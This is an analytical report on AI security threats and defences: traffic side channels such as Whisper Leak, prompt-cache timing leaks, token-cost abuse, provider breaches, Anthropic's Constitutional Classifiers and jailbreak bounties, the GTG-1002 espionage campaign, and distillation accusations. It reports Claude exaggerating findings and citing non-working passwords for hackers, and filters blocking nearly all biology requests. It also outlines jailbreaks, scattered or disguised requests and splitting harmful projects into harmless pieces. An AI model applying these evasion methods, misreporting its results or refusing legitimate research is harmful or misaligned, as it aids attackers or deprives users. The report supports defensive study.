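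In 2024, Weiss and colleagues published an earlier attack that used token lengths to guess the words in a response. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), that attack reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Whisper Leak tries to identify only the topic, so it can work even on some services that put several tokens in each packet.

McDonald and Bar Or tested Whisper Leak on one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also asked each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded packet sizes and times to tell the two groups of questions apart, holding back 20 of the 100 wordings for the final test.

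Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, and recall is the share of conversations about the subject that the classifier flags. The study's main score averages precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing would get about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%) leaked less.

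### One conversation in 10,000

Those scores come from a test in which the sensitive subject was common. Suppose instead that a watcher records a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, and can choose between three classifiers.

| Classifier | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 99.990% |
| Catches 95%, with a 1% false-positive rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% |
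| Catches 20%, with a 0.001% false-positive rate | 20 | 10 | 67% | 99.991% |

The second classifier misses almost none of its targets, but more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent. The third misses most of its targets, but two out of three people it flags are real targets, which is accurate enough for police deciding whom to question. Overall accuracy is useless for choosing between them because the classifier that flags nothing scores almost as well as the best.

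McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to the same ratio, one target conversation per 10,000 others. These are some of the models, with the company that hosted each:

| Model | Main score | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
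| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

For 17 models the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, but the test was too small to show that the classifier never raises false alarms. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would produce the 10.5% precision projected for GPT-4.1 mini, so 100% seems to mean that no false alarm occurred in a sample of roughly that size. Zero in 2,340 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.13%. At that rate, a classifier with 20% recall would raise about 64 false alarms for every correct flag, a precision of 1.5%. Microsoft's blog post on the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the precision figures are projections limited by the data.

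The classifiers may also have learned to recognise one particular answer rather than the subject of money laundering in general, because all the target prompts were variants of one question and their answers were probably much alike. The researchers did not test a wider range of questions on the subject.

But a real watcher would have advantages that the study left out. In an extended test on GPT-4o with 121,111 recorded conversations, the score kept rising as the training data grew. A watcher can also wait until the same person has been flagged several times. With a false-positive rate of 0.13%, three innocent conversations would all be flagged about twice in a billion if the errors were independent. They wouldn't be quite independent, because someone who often asks legal questions will get similar-looking answers, but repetition would still help a lot.

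### Padding, grouping and decoy packets

A provider can add random text to each packet to disguise its size, send tokens in groups, or mix in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on versions of GPT-4o mini, which leaked badly and were hard to protect.

| Fix | Main score before | Main score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data in each packet |
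| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Usually 2 to 3 times the traffic |

Grouping worked much better on most of the other models in the simulation, where sending five or more tokens per packet removed most of the risk. But it is not dependable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time and the projected precision was still 100% at 5% recall.

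Stronger padding sharply increases the amount of data sent. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) tested fixes against a related attack that exploits speculative decoding, a technique that produces easy stretches of text several tokens at a time. Grouping tokens reduced the attack's accuracy by up to 50% without enlarging the packets' contents. Random padding reduced accuracy by 70% but made the contents up to 8.7 times larger. Padding every packet to the same size reduced accuracy by 98% but increased the contents to 230 times their original size.

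The providers that acted chose lower-overhead fixes. OpenAI and xAI deployed theirs in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random length called "obfuscation" to the stream, and Mistral adds a similar one called "p". Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered. The attack results for each model all predate the fixes.

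Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service. That might be justified even though the fixes lowered the attack's main score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. As the base-rate example shows, a few extra false alarms can ruin precision on a rare subject while barely changing the main score. The published tests of the fixes give only the main score, so outsiders can't check whether precision fell that much.

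Other research is less reassuring. *NetEcho* (2025) examined defences in seven deployments and reports recovering conversations, including prompts, with an average success rate of 95%. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) used 60,000 recorded exchanges with ten open models. Given only the response traffic, a classifier correctly identified the user's type of task, out of six, 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It also identified the task of a whole team of agents from one agent's traffic, with 66.5% or 78% accuracy, depending on how the team was organised.

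The most revealing features for identifying a model described bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction, and combined their size and timing. Hiding only size or only timing would therefore leave much of the signal. However, the classifier chose from a short list that always contained the right answer, an advantage that someone looking for one conversation in 10,000 would not have. The experiment also did not include the commercial providers' fixes.

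Users can partly protect themselves with a VPN, which Microsoft suggests. It hides the destination from a local observer, but *SkillWatermark* (2026) notes that changes in packet size and timing remain observable. Turning off streaming helps more because the whole answer arrives at once, but the user has to wait for it and an observer can still see its total length.

### Shared prompt caches

One customer can also use timing to learn about another, without access to the other's network traffic. Before a model writes its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. Providers often store the intermediate results, called the key-value cache, and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same text, so the later answer starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, an attacker can infer from a fast start that someone else recently sent that text.

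*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. One account played the victim and sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else's prompt could match it by accident. Another account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured how long the first token took. The researchers collected 250 such timings and 250 for entirely new prompts, then used a statistical test to see whether the first group was faster. They required a result that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests.

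Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. At least five made changes after hearing from the researchers. A test on the chat models cost at most $8.44, so price would not deter an attacker.

The attack is better at confirming a guess than at reading an unknown prompt. The guess has to match from the first token, and Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional correct token. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess enters the cache. Standard forms are more exposed than free text. If a law firm always uses the same long template and changes only the client's name, an attacker who knows the template has far fewer possibilities to try.

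The control is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to have little downside, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. *Mirage* (2026) treats the loss of reuse between customers as a real drawback, and notes that the alternative, delaying fast answers, cancels the benefit of caching. How much reuse is lost depends on how many customers send the same long instructions.

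A compromise is to share only the opening that prompts have in common. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the leak in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, where the first token arrived in about a fifth of the usual time if the prompt was cached. Addagada proposes adding a secret value for each customer to the cache's labels from the point where prompts start to differ, so that the private part of a prompt can never match another customer's. This keeps an estimated 93% of the benefit, but only in simulation, and it works only if the boundary comes before anything private.

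Separating caches by customer may also be too coarse. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model may send all its users' prompts through one account. A cache limited to that account keeps other companies out, but the chatbot's users could still probe one another's prompts.

### Requests, tokens and tool calls

Each answer uses the operator's computing time, so an attacker can do harm by asking for too much. The easiest way is to use a stolen access key, because the bill goes to the key's owner. Some servers might not require a key. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate.

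Many services limit the number of requests, which works when requests cost about the same, but requests to language models don't. Suppose a company allows 1,000 requests per key per day and pays $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An ordinary question uses 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. A thief could paste in a document of 200,000 tokens and ask for 20,000 tokens back.

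An agent can cost even more, because the model rereads its growing context window after each tool call. If the window starts at 1,000 tokens and each of 50 tool calls adds 4,000, the model runs 51 times and reads 5.15 million tokens for one request.

| 1,000 requests of this kind | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1.3 million | $5 |
| Long documents and answers | 220 million | $600 |
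| Agent tasks with 50 tool calls | 5.15 billion | $10,300, counting input only |

All three rows stay within the request limit. A limit of 5 million tokens a day would not affect the ordinary user, but it would stop the long documents after 22 requests (about $13) and the agent during its first task (about $10). Caching would make the agent's rereading cheaper, but the order of the rows would probably stay the same. The software has to check the limit between steps of the agent's loop, because a check when the request arrives would run before the task has used any tokens.

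Tool calls need their own limit because their cost may not depend on the number of tokens. A call of 30 tokens can start a database query that runs for an hour or rent a machine for a week. Limits also need to apply both to each key and to the company as a whole, or a thief with 20 keys gets 20 allowances. A thief can also use up a hard limit and lock out the owner, so a warning should go out earlier, say at half the allowance.

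Costs can rise without any unusual requests. *FragToken* (Xu, 2026) describes a tampered model that splits words into more tokens than necessary. The answer looks normal, but across four models the token count averaged 1.99 to 2.46 times the usual number. Limits on users would penalise people who did not cause the increase. An operator could instead convert a sample of answers back into tokens with the standard method and compare the count with the number billed.

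### Prompts on the provider's servers

TLS protects a prompt only on its way to the provider, whose server normally decrypts it to run the model. The simplest control is short retention, or zero data retention, under which the provider does not routinely keep prompts and answers after processing them. This leaves less for a later intruder to steal, but it does not stop an intruder who is already on the server from copying prompts as they arrive.

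Breaches at AI providers exposed users' prompts in 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment by the security company Dragos, which sent two million prompts containing bait to AI services. The bait included fake Amazon cloud keys, each unique to one prompt, so any attempt to use a key revealed which prompt someone had read. At least three providers had suffered breaches, and all three learned of them from the researchers, according to the Chinese-language digest *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). In two of the breaches, the stolen prompts included some marked for zero retention. Dragos sells security products and so has an interest in reporting breaches, but a stranger's use of a key that existed only in a prompt is strong evidence that the prompt leaked.

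*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes how OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such providers, responded. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. A retention promise also has to cover security tools. One provider, MiniMax, explained that its security monitoring had been extracting web addresses from requests, including requests marked for zero retention, and automatically visiting some of those addresses.

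Confidential computing is a direct defence against the intruder. The prompt travels encrypted to a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, identifying exactly which code is running, and that the user's software can check it before sending anything. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the approach, and Anthropic has published a design.

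An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe, so a program that forwards prompts to a thief can have a valid certificate. Someone has to inspect the source code, and the user's software has to refuse a certificate that doesn't match it. If a reseller decrypts the prompt on the way, the reseller can read it before the protection starts. Miller reports that one of the three providers OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which runs models only on confidential-computing hardware. Confidential computing also leaves packet sizes and timing visible, so it would not stop Whisper Leak.

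A more ambitious method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a server run a model on a prompt without decrypting it. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, judge existing systems to be far from practical use.

Prompts can leak before any of these controls apply. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined the websites and apps of nine chat services and found that several services sent conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with identifiers that could link them to a user. Customers can also expose data by publishing logs. Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, highlights research that recovered 182 credentials from encrypted reasoning in public logs, which the logs' owners could not read.

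Passwords and access keys are therefore best kept out of prompts. Dragos also recommends that developers plant fake credentials in the material they send and treat any use of one as a breach.

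## Constitutional Classifiers: blocking requests for dangerous knowledge

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike most of the controls described so far, they protect other people from the user. Restricting the model's tools would do little to prevent this kind of misuse, because the answer itself is harmful.

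Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak can get past that training. The classifiers are a second barrier, aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on nearly every question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that making such a weapon takes many steps and that a novice cannot check whether any one answer is right. A novice therefore needs a universal jailbreak, because a single lucky answer is of little use.

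### From a list of rules to a filter

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that Claude may and may not produce. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Listing permitted content keeps the filter from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

Language models turn the list into training data. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, permitted and forbidden, and then answers them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise more than one wording. Contractors supply additional harmless requests.

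Anthropic then used the data to train two language models as classifiers. One checked the user's input. The other checked Claude's answer as it streamed to the user, estimating after each token the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software cut the answer off.

Software cannot take back text that the user has already read, and a single high estimate from the classifier, at any token, stops the answer. Training therefore starts by scoring the estimate at each token separately, then gradually shifts to scoring the highest estimate so far, which determines whether the answer stops.

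### The 2025 tests

The best-known results come from different versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a strict prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 took an active part, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well for detail as an unrestricted model's answer.

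None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Some of the best reports mainly exploited the grading, collecting points with very long answers. Another seemed to succeed because of a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons only, using a longer list of harmless content. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Running the model took 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The rise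 was larger for questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the same methods to all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore spent on a filter that was impractical to deploy, while the version with low overhead was tested only against automated attacks. A public challenge in February 2025 gave people a week to get a Claude model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and the 339 who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

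The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

Willison objected at the time to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend their focus with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step of a process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This argument works for a novice who needs every step, but it is much weaker for a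 trained chemist who is stuck on only two, because 0.6² is 36%. Tests for universal jailbreaks therefore measure protection against novices better than protection against experts.

### Judging the whole exchange

Later testing exposed a weakness in having separate classifiers for input and output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered a request so that no part of it looked harmful, and others that disguised the answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the request. These attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

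Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the model's answer against it as the answer is generated. It needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers adopted a two-stage review like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier that needs less computation screens exchanges first and passes only doubtful ones to the exchange classifier.

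The final version makes the first stage almost free by reusing work that Claude has already done. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned values, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would take about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

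Harmful answers often begin harmlessly, which complicates training the probe. If training treated every token of a harmful answer as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't end an answer.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of a month's real traffic to a second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The combination works better than either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

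The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here means one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
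| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs roughly 1% of the computation used to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the older design in the table, and the two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates than the final system. The 0.05% is also, in a sense, a projection, because the classifiers only scored traffic during the month measured and didn't block any of it.

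The falling numbers are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, testers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one serious jailbreak almost half the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one, which is stronger evidence for judging the whole exchange. But this comparison is rough because the questions, rewards and guarded models changed between tests.

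Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled team could do.

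### Ten harmful requests in a million

Even with a false-refusal rate of 0.05%, the base-rate problem from Whisper Leak applies. Suppose Claude receives one million requests, ten of them seriously harmful. At that rate, the filter wrongly flags about 500 legitimate requests. Even if it also catches all ten harmful ones, fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are harmful.

At that ratio, it is reasonable to withhold an answer when the filter flags a request, but not to close the user's account. A provider that banned every user after a single flag would ban about 50 innocent users for each guilty one.

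Escalation reduces the number of requests refused. If the probe escalates 5.5% of the million requests, 55,000 go to the second stage, which clears all but about 500. Refusing everything the probe found suspicious would turn away all 55,000, and the 2025 prototype would have turned away 440,000.

The average false-refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. If 10,000 of the million requests concern biology or chemistry, and all 500 false alarms fall among them, the false-refusal rate for those requests is 5%, a hundred times the average. This split is invented, but a skew towards scientific requests is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

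### How long the experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures safeguards by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), but the time this took varied greatly. Xander Davies (2025), the head of the red team, gave two further comparisons in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*.

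| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The 10-minute attack in the first row used a jailbreak that was already public, while the later system required a new one. AISI links this kind of progress to extra layers of defence, including Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's safety training. More capable models were not much harder to break in a public competition, where general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies therefore attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards.

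AISI doesn't name the systems, so readers can't use these times to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or treat the seven hours as a score for Constitutional Classifiers. Davies confirms that the team found attacks while working with Anthropic on the classifiers and with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and helped the companies fix them.

Seven hours of work would hardly deter a hostile government. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but a novice could use a jailbreak that an expert had published. The time matters mostly because it gives the provider a chance to notice the failed attempts and respond. AISI also cautions that its tests measure whether a model complies, and that a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

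Attackers have also kept improving. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team later got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

OpenAI's defences have become more like Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI design in which a quick check for biological topics determined whether a classifier that used more compute would run. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations to detect hacking but not weapons requests. In OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially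 high-risk.

### The burden on biologists

In June 2026 Anthropic accepted a much higher false-alarm rate than the 0.05% above when it released Claude Fable 5. It kept its narrow weapons classifiers and added much broader ones for biology, chemistry and some other subjects. When a broad classifier fires, the software sends the request to a weaker Claude model instead of refusing it. Anthropic estimated at launch that its safeguards, including those for hacking and other subjects, would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. The effect on biologists was far greater, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad.

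Anthropic's defence is that dangerous and beneficial biology overlap. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request about such work could come from a drug company or a poisoner, and a skilled attacker will try to sound like the drug company. Anthropic had also concluded that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so stopping only novices no longer seemed enough.

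Two months after launch, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often. The change helped students and doctors most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

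Anthropic argues that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. That is a good argument for the launch, since people in other fields got the model sooner and biologists still got answers from a capable model, but it becomes less persuasive the longer the block lasts. When Fable 5.1 was released in September, Anthropic judged that it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and kept the same biological safeguards. For professional researchers, the remedy is looser filters after an identity check, because no filter can reliably infer a person's intentions from a technical question.

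### Requests in harmless pieces

An attacker can split a dangerous project into questions that are each harmless on their own. Some participants in the 2025 bounty tried this, but none of them achieved a universal jailbreak this way. The exchange classifier makes the tactic even harder within one conversation, because the pieces have to come together somewhere in the text it reads.

If an attacker spreads the questions over many conversations or accounts and assembles the answers on paper, no single exchange contains anything to flag. The usual reply, that this takes expertise, is reasonable for novices. The attacker has to know which questions to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and fit the results together, and someone who can do all that needs less help in the first place. But a trained chemist may still need help with two missing steps, and an attacker could ask a less well-guarded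 model to break the request into harmless-looking questions.

A better classifier for single exchanges can't close this gap, because the evidence is in the pattern across exchanges. OpenAI reports that it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from other conversations. Using that context requires the provider to keep and link a user's conversations, which conflicts with the short retention periods that protect prompts from theft.

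### Models that anyone can download

None of this works on an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the model itself and anyone can run it without the classifiers. AISI adds that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and that the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer. If an open model is good enough to help make a weapon, an attacker has no reason to spend seven hours on a guarded one.

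AISI replies that the most capable models usually appear first as closed products, and good filters on these delay the point when anyone can misuse their newest abilities. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". On this view, a filter that eventually fails can still be worthwhile if governments and companies use the delay to strengthen other defences.

The buffer is short, though. In December 2025 AISI cited outside estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. Its own tests of hacking ability, from July 2026, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap in biology may differ, but a few months is little time to improve vaccine production or the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

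Developers of open models can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. AISI tested this on open protein models in October 2026. The filtering removed the harmful abilities with little damage to the useful ones, but further training by a user may restore the harmful abilities.

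## Espionage and model copying: detecting misuse across accounts

An attacker might split a weapons project into harmless requests, and the same method works for other kinds of misuse. Hackers can divide an espionage operation into small technical jobs, and a rival company can train its own model on the answers to millions of reasonable questions.

### The GTG-1002 operation

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

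The hackers built software around Claude Code that split each attack into tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. One instance might scan a network for weaknesses, while another tested whether a password worked or sorted the contents of a database. Security staff do the same tasks legitimately, and an instance working on one task could not see the wider operation. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

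People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The person's share of the time on that job was about 3 or 4%, so the 80 to 90% estimate must be based on something other than time, but Anthropic doesn't explain what.

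Claude also exaggerated findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At the operation's peak, Claude was handling several operations per second, far more than a person could direct. Investigators spent ten days tracing the activity, banning accounts as they found them and notifying victims and the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for hacking and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic doesn't say how long the operation had been running before anyone noticed, so outsiders can't judge how well the original detection worked.

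### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check this account. The report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces other organisations can look for in their own logs, such as an attacker's network addresses. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. The Stack quotes a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

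CyberScoop quotes another critic, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things". Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but argues that the danger came from having an AI coordinate them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, later compared the group with hundreds of other accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking. GTG-1002 used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, but it received the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it linked them. This result fits Anthropic's argument but doesn't independently confirm it, since Anthropic designed the score.

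Later evidence has weakened the doubts of some researchers, who pointed to the low success rate and questioned whether AI agents could do such work at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes criminals, lone hackers and a Russian espionage group using similar methods. A Microsoft report from July also describes part of the Russian campaign, which attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. The September report lists hostile domains and network addresses for some of its cases, which answers the earlier criticism for those cases but not for GTG-1002.

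### Training a copy on a model's answers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers.

In distillation, the copier sends a prompt to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answer. It then trains another model, the student, to reproduce that answer one token at a time. The student assigns a probability to each token the teacher wrote, and training adjusts the student's parameters to make those tokens more likely. In the simplest version, training minimises this quantity:

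loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the student's probability for it. A developer can also have the teacher grade answers and use the grades as rewards to train the student with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

None of this recovers Claude's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. The student has its own parameters and resembles Claude only as far as its training reproduces Claude's behaviour. Someone who stole Claude's parameters from a server, by contrast, could run Claude itself.

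A distilled copy also lacks the classifiers that guard Claude. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects.

The February accusations rest on different evidence for each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence of a common source |
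|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata leading to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating computers, vision | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, shared infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

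The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which an active customer could easily produce. One typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, also revealed little by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Suspiciously, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic also moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

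The reported numbers have since grown. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June letter to US senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. By September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and it had accused seven Chinese companies since February. The two Alibaba figures cover different but overlapping periods, so they don't show how fast the copying grew.

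### Replies to the accusations

Most of the published rebuttals come from people outside the accused companies. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, who formerly ran a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, describing distillation as a widely used technique and the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. SenseTime also has an interest in the dispute, because Anthropic later accused it of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

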